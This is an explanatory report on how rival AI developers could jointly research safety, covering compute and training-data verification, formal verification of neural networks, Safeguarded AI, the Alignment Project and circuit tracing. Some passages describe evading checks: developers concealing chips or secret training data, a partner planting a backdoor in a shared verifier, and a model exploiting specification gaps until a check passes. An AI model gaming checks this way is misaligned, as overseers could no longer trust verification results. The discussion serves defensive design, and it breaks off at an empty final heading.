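The World Internet Conference assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of advanced AI. Most were stronger in setting up institutions than in evaluation or verification. This shows a need for better methods in both areas, but not that rivals could develop them together safely.

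### Checking claims about AI work

Verification of claims is the strongest candidate for joint research and does well on all three questions about gains. A method that works for only one developer is of little use, because the aim is to hold several developers to the same promise. Joint work would also spare each developer from designing its own method and then persuading its rivals to accept it. Trust matters more here than in the other three areas, because a check fails if one side does not believe its result.

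Take a claim about computing power. Suppose that developers have agreed to use no more than 10²⁶ calculations to train any one model, and that a company says it trained its latest model on 10,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, the total is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The company has kept well within the limit. But if it really used 40,000 chips, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶ and it would have broken the agreement. A checker therefore needs evidence about the number of chips, how long they ran and how hard they worked. Devices in the chips might record some of this, and inspectors might count the machines. Bucknall and colleagues note that such methods would have to withstand physical tampering or have other checks behind them, for example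 spot checks on shipments of chips. They describe the development of these methods as "nascent".

Suppose a company says that it trained a model on a particular dataset, which contained no instructions for making pathogens. Reading the dataset isn't enough to verify this, because the company might have used other material as well. The company could save copies of the model at many points during training. A checker would then pick some of the intervals between copies at random, repeat the training with the declared data, and see whether each result matches the next saved copy. If there are 1,000 intervals and the company used secret data in 50 of them, repeating 60 gives about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of those. The checker must also confirm that the last copy is the model the company released. Repeated training may not give exactly the same numbers, so the partners would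 have to agree on how large a difference is suspicious.

Verification suits joint work because both sides have to trust the method, whatever result it gives. Rivals can dismiss a favourable result from a device that the company being checked supplied itself, and the company can dismiss an accusation based on a rival's device or refuse to have that device in its data centre. Bucknall and colleagues argue that trusted international agreements will probably require every layer of hardware, software and procedure to be open to checking, so it would help for the parties to work together from the lowest layer possible. Joint development can also ensure that the tool works with each partner's equipment. As a precedent, Bucknall and colleagues cite the Cold War's Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for nuclear verification, making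 progress on arms control easier.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives this research a similar place. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training. Verification is central to the plan because the parties do not trust each other. Research on it would start early, and pairs of countries would try out the methods before a broader agreement. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), several technical problems must still be solved before countries could show each other that their AI systems have particular properties, and the work also needs experts in designing institutions.

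In July 2026, employees of the leading developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools of this general kind. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,171 signatories in late July and 1,386 when Fudenberg and Koh later cited it. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They feared that automated AI research could make progress too fast for people to understand or control the systems it produces. They wrote that competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" to set the pace for all of them.

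The letter does not mention verification by name and, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, does not call for a stop or a pause. But companies could hardly slow down together without a way to tell whether the others were slowing down too, a connection Fortune (2026) also made in its report on the letter. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, commented beside his signature that he would like laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that OpenAI hoped to contribute to work led by the US government "alongside other labs". Anthropic welcomed the agreement on the need for tools. Neither company's statement committed it to a particular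 project.

It makes sense for developers to start joint work on verification, meaning methods for checking that promises are kept, before they agree on any limits. The methods are immature, and negotiators would find it hard to settle on a limit that nobody knew how to check. The risk is that developers might build a good tool and then never agree on a limit, which would leave the tool with little use.

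### When safety research makes models more capable

The main objection to joint safety research is that it is often hard to separate from research on making models more powerful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. A developer can use this to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the same procedure also makes the model a better product by teaching it to follow instructions and give useful answers. A company that shares an improved version of the technique with a rival may therefore also be giving away a commercial advantage.

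Making a model more reliable can also speed up its adoption without adding to its abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists concerns about reliability and security among the main obstacles to adopting AI agents, and presents progress in these areas as helping innovation as much as safety. Customers would benefit from safer agents, but if developers responded by releasing more powerful agents sooner, that could offset part of the safety gain.

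One option is to choose projects where the link between safety and capability is weak. For example, a better way to count the calculations in a training run does not make the resulting model smarter. Similarly, in the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. These devices make a weapon safer without making it more destructive, and Bucknall and colleagues explain that early versions were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Training on human feedback is different, because the same process makes a model both safer and more capable.

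Defenders of joint work can also argue that it may add little to capabilities compared with developers' direct efforts to improve their models. Bucknall and colleagues make this argument about evaluations, and a similar one about infrastructure, since much of the infrastructure for building AI already exists. The argument is reasonable for most projects, but it is not a safe general rule. For example, the instruction "think step by step" is only a few words long, yet it improved results on many tasks. A technique that adds little to the best models could also help a less advanced partner catch up.

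*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligent AI, so every state has reason to share solutions, even ones it found alone. It suggests that joint safety research might succeed even if other initiatives fail. This is a good argument for sharing methods that mainly keep AI systems under control, but a much weaker one for sharing methods that mainly strengthen a competitor, since the leader might then cut its own precautions to stay ahead.

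Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer may decide not to pursue a project, even alone, if the result could advance dangerous capabilities. For other projects, the partners could ask whether a company that cared nothing about safety would pay for the result. Such a company would want a better way to train models on human feedback, but it would have no use for a device that proved how many chips it had used.

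## What formal verification can prove about AI systems

Formal verification is the first item on the 2019 list of possible joint projects. What developers could gain from joint work on it depends on which properties people can state exactly and how large a system the proofs can handle.

### A small network by hand

To formally verify a system, an engineer writes the specification as a formula, describes the system in mathematics, proves that the system as described meets the formula, and runs a separate program to check the proof.

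The network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which each lie between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units and one output:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

ReLU, a very common building block of neural networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The specification is that *y* stays below 1.5 for every allowed pair of inputs. The three equations describe the network completely, so the second step is already done.

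The proof attempt that needs the least computation tracks only the smallest and largest values that each part could take. The differences *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁ both lie between −1 and 1, so *h*₁ and *h*₂ each lie between 0 and 1, which puts *y* between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the attempt fails, even though the property is true. The calculation leaves out the fact that *h*₁ is positive only when *x*₁ is the larger input and *h*₂ only when *x*₂ is, so they can't both be positive.

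Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, then *h*₂ = 0 and *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If *x*₂ is larger, then *h*₁ = 0 and *y* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1. These are the only cases, so *y* never exceeds 1 and the property holds.

Interval bounds are an incomplete method. If they succeed, the property is true, but if they fail, it may still be true or false. Splitting is a complete method because, with enough time, it either proves the property or finds an input that breaks it. If the specification had required *y* to be below 0.9, the first case would have led to the counterexample *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0.

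The problem with splitting is the number of cases it can create. Every ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs 0, so each unit whose state is undetermined can double the number of cases. Ten undetermined units give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Practical tools therefore calculate bounds first and split only where the bounds are too loose. They also use better bounds than intervals. For any *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is never more than (*z* + 1)/2. Applying this to both hidden units gives

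*y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

Straight-line bounds work better here because they track how each quantity depends on the inputs, so the inputs cancel and the proof succeeds without splitting. In a deep network, these bounds become looser with each layer, so the tool still has to split.

### What the best tools can handle

Teams from universities and research institutes have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 at the VNN-COMP competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which 11 teams entered 13 tools. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

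The winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, which combines straight-line bounds with splitting. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple searched for counterexamples and then tried bounds, but never split. It solved 1,551 problems, proving the property in only 544. Splitting probably accounts for most of the difference, though some may come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran on a machine of equal cost but without the graphics processor that the winner used.

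The results for each benchmark are more informative than the overall 94 per cent, which is not a forecast for a new network. Nearly a third of the problems came from one benchmark with very small networks, and without it the winner's share falls to 91 per cent. Some contributors had also removed the easiest problems from their sets, which lowers the figure.

| Network's task | Parameters | Property | Problems | Best share solved |
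|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Suitable turn advice in stated situations | 186 | 100% |
| Recognising objects (VGG-16) | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 100% |
| Recognising objects (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after small changes to the image | 200 | 80% |
| Recognising objects (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label when each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range | 200 | 61.5%, leaving out one unconfirmed claim |
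| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label after small changes to the image | 45 | 80%, all counterexamples |

The collision-avoidance networks show how much the methods have improved. Each network has 300 hidden units, and in the original study some properties took days to check and other checks never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a time limit of under two minutes per problem.

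The difficulty of a proof depends on the type of network as well as its size. The winner proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, but fewer than two thirds of those for vision transformers with under 80,000. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, and their internal operations are harder to bound than ReLU. The contributors had already made these vision transformers easier to verify by using only two or three layers and replacing one awkward component. The networks label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over two million times as many as these transformers.

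No tool proved any of the traffic sign properties. The winner found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems, so those properties were false. In each case, a small change to the image fools the network. A verifier that finds such failures is useful to developers even when it proves no properties.

The transformer row leaves out a result from a tool called ACT, which reported that all 200 properties hold, because nobody can say whether this is right. When a tool reports that a property fails, it must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. A report that a property holds comes with no such evidence and counts as wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample. The benchmark's contributors had already removed problems with easily found counterexamples, so a wrong answer would be hard to catch. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

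Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955, which its author blames on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The winner gave one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues describe having tools produce proofs that another program can check as a longer-term goal. Most verification of neural networks therefore still lacks the fourth step of the method, and users have to trust a large and complicated program.

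Rounding is another difficulty, because the mathematics usually treats a network's values as exact, while a computer rounds them at every step. An output very close to the limit can therefore fall on one side of it in the proof and on the other when the network runs. The 2026 rules allow for this by tolerating an error of 0.0001 in the outputs. A tool loses no points for a counterexample that breaks the property only with that tolerance, but its answer cannot overturn another tool's claim that the property holds.

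### A common format and a common test

VNN-COMP is also an example of infrastructure that rivals share. Every network comes in the standard ONNX format and every property in the standard VNN-LIB format. A VNN-LIB file describes the counterexample the tool should look for. For the small network above, the conditions would be 0 ≤ *x*₁ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ *x*₂ ≤ 1 and *y* ≥ 1.5. If no inputs satisfy all of them, the property holds.

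The first version of VNN-LIB had no precise grammar, and each team wrote its own program to read the files, so the programs accepted slightly different input. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made readers for several programming languages. It can also express properties that involve more than one network, which a developer could use to check whether an updated network ever gives a different answer from the old one. All the main-track benchmarks came in the new format in its first year.

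The teams write most of the tests themselves. The winner's team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 main benchmarks, and several organisers entered their own tools. A team could propose problems that suit its own tool, but two rules limit this danger. A benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for it, and each one carries the same weight in the final score. The winner gave its only wrong answer on a benchmark that its own team had contributed.

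*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 16 main benchmarks. A year later, the competition had eleven teams and 24 main benchmarks. The teams design the test together but build their verifiers separately, and they do not have to publish them. For example, the third-place tool, PyRAT from the French research institute CEA-List, is closed source. This arrangement could suit AI developers, who would be far more willing to share a test than the system being tested.

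### Why "harmless" is hard to prove

Formal verification needs a property written as a formula, such as "the label does not change when no pixel changes by more than ε." Language models are much harder to verify than image classifiers, mainly because a property like "the answer is harmless" is not a formula.

Text has no equivalent of ε, the limit on how much an input may be changed. A slightly darker photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, but removing the word "not" from a sentence reverses its meaning. A complete rewording may preserve it. It is also unclear how to define the forbidden outputs. A description of how a disease spreads helps a nurse and might help an attacker, so the harm depends on what the reader does next, which isn't in the text.

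Formal verification could help show that an AI system is harmless only if someone finds a definition of harmlessness that a computer can evaluate. Philosophers might instead find a convincing definition that no computer can evaluate, or there may be no convincing definition at all. Without a computable definition, a developer could train a second network to judge whether answers are harmful, then try to prove that the system never produces an answer the judge rejects. But such a proof would show only that the judge accepts every answer the system produces, and the judge could be wrong.

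One of the VNN-COMP benchmarks, safeNLP, shows what researchers can do with text today. It concerns questions in which a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and requests for medical advice. The contributors proceeded as follows:

- They took a sentence and produced variants of it with the same meaning, by changing letters and words and by having a language model rephrase it.
- They used an existing language model to turn each variant into a list of numbers, which they reduced to 30.
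- They drew the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained all the variants of that sentence.
- They asked the verifiers to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same, correct label.

The classifier has about 4,000 parameters. The best tools settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 properties and finding counterexamples for the other 662. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers the whole box, but a new rewording of the question may fall outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the classifier's numerical inputs. Verified classifiers could still be useful for screening what users send to a larger system, as their makers suggest.

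### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think formal verification could do much more. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a family of methods that would provide quantitative guarantees about AI systems' effects on the world. The methods have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

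Such a guarantee can allow some risk, stating that the probability of an unacceptable effect is at most *δ* under every world model in a set *W*. The proposal uses a set of models because some uncertainties have no reliable probability estimate. Suppose that *δ* is one in a million, and that the risk of some action is one in ten million under one model, one in two million under a second and one in 500,000 under a third. The verifier must refuse a certificate because the risk exceeds *δ* under the third model.

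One of the proposal's examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. For any sequence a customer requests, a verifier would certify that the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) went further and imagined proofs at every stage of a possible attack. AI systems would not design a pathogen, chips would not run uncertified programs, and drones would not fly without a proof of safety.

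The strongest objections concern the world model. A proof is about a mathematical description of reality, so it is only as good as that description. Engineers used formal methods to check the design of a computer that helped NASA's Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. Their proof ruled out certain design errors, but it did not cover a faulty transistor or the physical process of landing. Self-driving cars are a closer comparison because they rely on machine learning. None comes with a proof that it will not crash, even though their makers have strong commercial reasons to want one.

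Biology is much harder to model than traffic. To show that a new virus could not harm people, a verifier would need a reliable model of how it behaves in a human body. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, a notable achievement. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls proofs of this kind "wildly past the state of the art" and compares the progress they would need to a thousand years of microbiology. Even a perfect model would have to start from the actual state of the body. When scientists at Google mapped one cubic millimetre of a human brain, about a millionth of the whole, the data filled 1.4 petabytes.

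A proof about a physical machine also applies only if the actual machine matches the one described in the proof. Somebody would have to inspect the machine repeatedly for defects and hidden changes. People who use a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether the model answering them is the one that was proved safe. They would need verification of claims about the model, which is a separate problem.

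Omohundro has replied to several of these objections. He accepts that formal methods are not yet widely used, but argues that engineers don't have to verify existing systems because they can design new ones so that proofs are possible. He also points out that engineering disciplines already have formal models of their fields, with rules for safe design. He wants to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI, which is a narrower aim than a guarantee against all harm. He would do this with software that has no security holes and hardware that does not leak secrets. An untrusted AI system could propose a design along with a proof, and people could use the design safely if a trusted program accepted the proof.

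Proving that a particular system is secure is much more plausible than proving that an AI system will never harm anything through its own requests, because the verifier has to consider only the system being protected. A proof about the AI system's requests would have to cover every system it could reach, since a series of ordinary messages might set off an unknown bug in somebody else's server. An AI system could also cause harm outside the protected infrastructure, so provable security would at best supplement other safety work.

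Developers can avoid modelling the world in detail by proving a narrower property. For example, the makers of a DNA synthesis machine could prove that it makes only sequences on an approved list, rather than that it makes nothing harmful. Existing methods for verifying software could probably handle the control program. Biologists would have to make the hard judgements when compiling the list, which would sometimes block legitimate research. The proof would guarantee only that the machine's software keeps to the list, so safety would depend on which sequences the biologists had approved.

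### Proofs about software

Software offers the best evidence of what formal verification can achieve. A well-known case is seL4, the core of a small operating system, which controls what every other program on the computer may do. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that its 8,700 lines of C code always behave as the specification requires, assuming that the hardware, the compiler and a small amount of lower-level code work correctly. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of code, and took about 20 person-years, including the time spent on reusable tools and libraries.

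AI developers could use this kind of verified software to guard a model's weights, and also to keep an AI agent out of files it has no permission to read. The proof would hold regardless of the agent's goals or intelligence, as long as its assumptions are true. But verifying a few thousand lines can take 20 person-years, so it is practical only for the small part of a company's software that matters most.

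Language models may reduce this cost. They suit the task because a proof checker tests every proof in the same way, whoever wrote it, so a model's failed attempts do no harm as long as the checker rejects them and accepts a correct one. For *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) gave language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded in 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically, but in only 27 per cent of those in Lean, where the author usually has to spell out more of the argument. Most of the programs were short, so these results are weak evidence of how models would perform on a system as complex as seL4. Newer models may also do considerably better than those tested in 2025.

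AI has also started to write verifiers. The runner-up at VNN-COMP 2026 was Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University produced in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It solved 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no wrong answers. That is impressive, since the leading tools grew out of years of research. But nobody has proved that Vibecheck itself is correct. It has only been tested, and the competition shows how easily such programs can contain errors. If a verifier produced a checkable proof with each answer, it would matter much less whether a person or a machine wrote the verifier.

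Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. He argues that a plan to build such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

### Has specification become the bottleneck?

If machines write more of the proofs, people will spend more of their time deciding what to prove, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets this specification, because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

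A specification for protecting model weights could have similar gaps. A program that denies everyone access, including the company's own engineers, would satisfy the requirement that no unauthorised user can read the file. So would a program that lets an authorised user copy the file to an unprotected computer. The second gap is more dangerous because the program would seem to work. A language model that tries many programs until one passes the check could well find such a gap without intending to cheat.

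For ordinary software, the bottleneck seems to be moving from proof to specification, although proofs about large systems still take a lot of work. The benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues only partly supports this, because it supplied the specifications and did not test whether models could write good ones. For neural networks, proof is still a bottleneck. The properties in the VNN-COMP benchmarks are already precise, but the tools still cannot prove or disprove many of them. For large language models, both steps are unsolved. No one has adequately formalized the properties people care about most, and no existing verifier could handle a network of that size even if they had.

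### What developers could share

Specifications are a good place for developers to start. Every company that runs AI agents needs to confine them and control access to its weights, and the requirements are probably much the same everywhere. Rivals might also notice conditions missing from each other's drafts. A company can publish the rule that its access program must obey without publishing the program, although a very detailed rule could reveal how its systems work.

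Libraries of finished proofs save the most repeated work. Mathlib, the shared library for Lean, contains most of an undergraduate mathematics course, so its users can build on those results without proving them again. Developers could add proofs about common building blocks, such as encryption, file permissions and the software that isolates one program from another.

Shared verifiers need more care because, as Bucknall and colleagues warn, a partner could hide a backdoor in software that rivals build together. A backdoor that made a verifier wrongly approve certain programs would be valuable to that partner. Checkable proofs would reduce this risk, since each company could run its own small checker instead of trusting the shared tool. The partners would still have to examine the specification line by line, because checkable proofs would not protect against flaws in it.

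Benchmarks carry less risk, and VNN-COMP shows that competing teams can run them together. It lacks problems drawn from the systems that the leading AI developers worry about. These companies could contribute simplified versions of small transformers, filters for dangerous requests or parts of their access-control software that reveal no secrets. Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft systems, has similarly contributed networks that predict when aircraft parts will wear out.

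Models trained to write proofs would be the hardest thing for developers to share. Even a company with no interest in safety would want one, because a model that proves its programs correct is also a better programmer. Developers have good reason to keep these models private but pool the specifications and test problems used to judge whether the proofs are useful.

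## How different kinds of expertise are combined

Most people who know how to write specifications and proofs work outside the companies that train the largest AI models. Joint research on such problems therefore has to combine several kinds of organisation, each with something the others find hard to get:

- Developers have first-hand knowledge of how they trained their models, besides the models themselves and the computing power.
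- Universities have specialists in proof theory, statistics and other fields in which few companies hire. These people can spend years on a question that may never lead to a product.
- Government institutes can use classified information about weapons and attackers. They can also call rivals to a meeting that none of the rivals would call.
- Independent groups, such as non-profit laboratories, have no AI product to defend, so they have less reason to play down a bad result.

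*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) looked at the British, American and Japanese institutes. None had regulatory powers, and one of their main functions was to connect government, industry and the rest of society. They also depend on industry and the rest of society for skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (AISI, *The Alignment Project*).

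### Why dividing the work pays

Suppose a developer and a university both study safeguards, and every finished result needs one experiment on a model and one proof. The developer is faster at both.

| | Weeks per experiment | Weeks per proof | Results in 18 weeks, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| University | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a developer and a university each have 18 weeks, and each result needs one proof and one experiment. The developer takes two weeks to write a proof and one to run an experiment, while the university takes three and six. Working apart, they finish 8 results. The developer can gain from working with a slower partner, because in the time it takes to write a proof it could run two experiments, while the university could run only half of one. If the university writes only proofs, it completes 6 in the 18 weeks. The developer writes another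 4 in 8 weeks and runs 10 experiments in the other 10. Together they finish 10 results. Economists call this comparative advantage: each party does more of the work at which it is relatively best, even if one party is better at everything.

The partners have to divide the work to suit the task. If the developer ran only experiments, they would have 18 experiments but only 6 proofs, and so 6 results, because each result needs both. They also need time to explain their work to each other. If that takes 3.6 of each team's 18 weeks, the total falls back to 8 results, the same number they would have produced separately.

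### Safeguarded AI

The Safeguarded AI programme set out to bring together mathematicians, verification engineers and machine learning researchers. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, has run it since 2024. Its first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of the proposal for guaranteed safe AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the budget at £59 million.

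ARIA's original plan had three parts. Theorists and engineers would create languages and software for describing a system and its surroundings and for checking proofs about them. Machine learning researchers would train AI systems to use these tools. Other teams would then test the results on problems such as running energy networks and planning clinical trials. ARIA hoped to produce a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

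ARIA lists 22 theory projects in *Safeguarded AI*. The researchers' fields include probability, proof theory, dynamical systems and category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. Most of the project leaders work at British universities. Others are at universities in Tallinn and Pisa, run small companies or work independently. ARIA asked the whole group to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the shared languages.

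The machine learning part never got beyond its first stage. ARIA had planned to give £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to one non-profit organisation, and it offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to write full proposals. It stopped the competition shortly before the deadline. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think that general models would soon have many of the abilities he had wanted a special team to develop, and that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants.

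In May 2026 the new director, Nora Ammann, set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. She moved the £18 million to the tools. She also thought an early international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. ARIA dropped the second stage of the industrial projects and shifted the applications work towards cybersecurity. As evidence that this can work, Ammann cites an American defence research programme in which verified software, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, one of them a helicopter with people on board.

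In early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, which is due to end in late 2027, had an open call for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. Funded teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate "red team", acting as an attacker, will try to break what they build. Applicants who lack some of the skills can look for partners through a matching service. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of its first cybersecurity call, which had been open until July.

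So far the programme has produced pieces of the planned toolkit and some early applications. Two of the funded theorists, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on combining stability proofs for the parts of a system into a proof for the whole. A team led by the start-up HASH built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains. Work on the tools is open source or permissively licensed by default, but teams working on applications may keep sensitive or commercially valuable parts private.

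Since the change of plan, much of the programme's machine learning expertise has come through commercial models, whose developers didn't have to join. Those developers may also benefit from the programme. Dalrymple expects them to train new models with the open toolkit, because it is much harder for a model to cheat a proof checker than ordinary software tests. That would make the toolkit more useful, but also make the models better at programming.

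### The Alignment Project

AISI's Alignment Project pools money from many backers to fund many small teams researching how to build AI that follows human intentions and stays under human control. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project started in July 2025 with just over £15 million and backers that included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, ARIA and the charity Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI, Microsoft and an Australian government department were among those that had joined by February 2026, when the total was £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

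More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI assessed them for relevance, feasibility and other qualities, then shortlisted 101. It worked with the shortlisted teams on their plans before outside experts and a moderation board made the final assessment. Sixty projects won grants. According to the UK government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the winners came from eight countries.

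Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, with an average of about £450,000. AISI can also offer cloud computing, credits for using commercial models over the internet, and regular contact with one of its own researchers. Three of the projects give a sense of the mix:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
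- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how incentives and information shape the behaviour of AI systems, including what a system should remember or deliberately forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. With today's methods it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a training run will settle on.

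The first grants date from February 2026, so it is too early to judge the research. AISI has published the full list of winners, but so far it describes only their aims. The fund's future is also uncertain. The February announcement promised a second round for the summer, but by August AISI said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

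### Tracing circuits inside language models

Five organisations worked together more closely in 2025 on a method for tracing the steps by which a language model reaches an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic had published the method in March of that year. In outline, it works like this:

1. The researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate part of the original model's internal computation. The transcoder breaks the activity into a large number of "features", only a few of which are active at any time.
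2. They look at the texts that activate a feature to work out what it represents. One feature may respond to Texas, for example.
3. For a single prompt, they calculate how strongly the active features influence one another and the answer. They draw the result as an "attribution graph". Whatever the transcoder failed to imitate appears in the graph as an error.
4. They suppress or strengthen some of the features and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

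Anthropic first used attribution graphs on its own models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. In May 2025 it released free software that applies the method to open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the software to researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, who worked with Decode Research. Decode runs Neuronpedia, a website where people can generate and explore the graphs without equipment of their own.

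Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode then published a joint report, *The Circuits Research Landscape*, in August. Anthropic supplied the method and spent a lot of time helping the others implement it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote a separate version that runs on few graphics processors. Goodfire, a company specialising in the inner workings of models, built its own version and used it on GPT-2. Google DeepMind contributed transcoders for its open Gemma model and a fast way to run the calculations in its own programming framework.

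The largest joint task was to compare transcoder designs. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) reports that four teams divided eleven types of transcoder between them and that one team alone would surely have been slower. Transcoders whose features can act on several later layers generally did better than those that treat each layer separately, even with the same number of parameters. The partners released their code, transcoders trained for two open models, and a video course.

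Lindsey and colleagues report that the new implementations reproduced many of Anthropic's original findings. The clearest example is a two-step question. Asked to complete "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma-2-2B first activated features for Texas and then features that promote the answer "Austin". The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Lin describes tests of this result on Neuronpedia. When the researchers suppressed the Texas step, the model answered "Albany", the capital of New York, and when they added a California feature, it answered "Sacramento".

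Other results matched less well. Goodfire gave GPT-2 the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" to see how it picks a number above 11. Researchers using another method had already described a mechanism for this task, but Goodfire saw a somewhat different one. Some features worked only for years ending in a number close to 11, and others promoted large numbers whatever the prompt. The mismatch was larger for addition. Earlier work had found evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with a kind of trigonometry, but the graphs showed something like a lookup table. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the transcoders caused this discrepancy, because they learn to preserve information but not its geometric arrangement.

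Neuronpedia now supports an extension of the method, built by a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, that also covers attention, the part of a model that moves information between words. A 2026 paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, casts some doubt on the need for special tools. It found that a model's ordinary neurons describe its activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders, which are close relatives of transcoders. On one grammar test, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. If the same is true of other tasks, researchers could skip the expensive first step of the method. Because the 2025 partners had released their tools, other people could test such alternatives against them.

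### What the partners need in common

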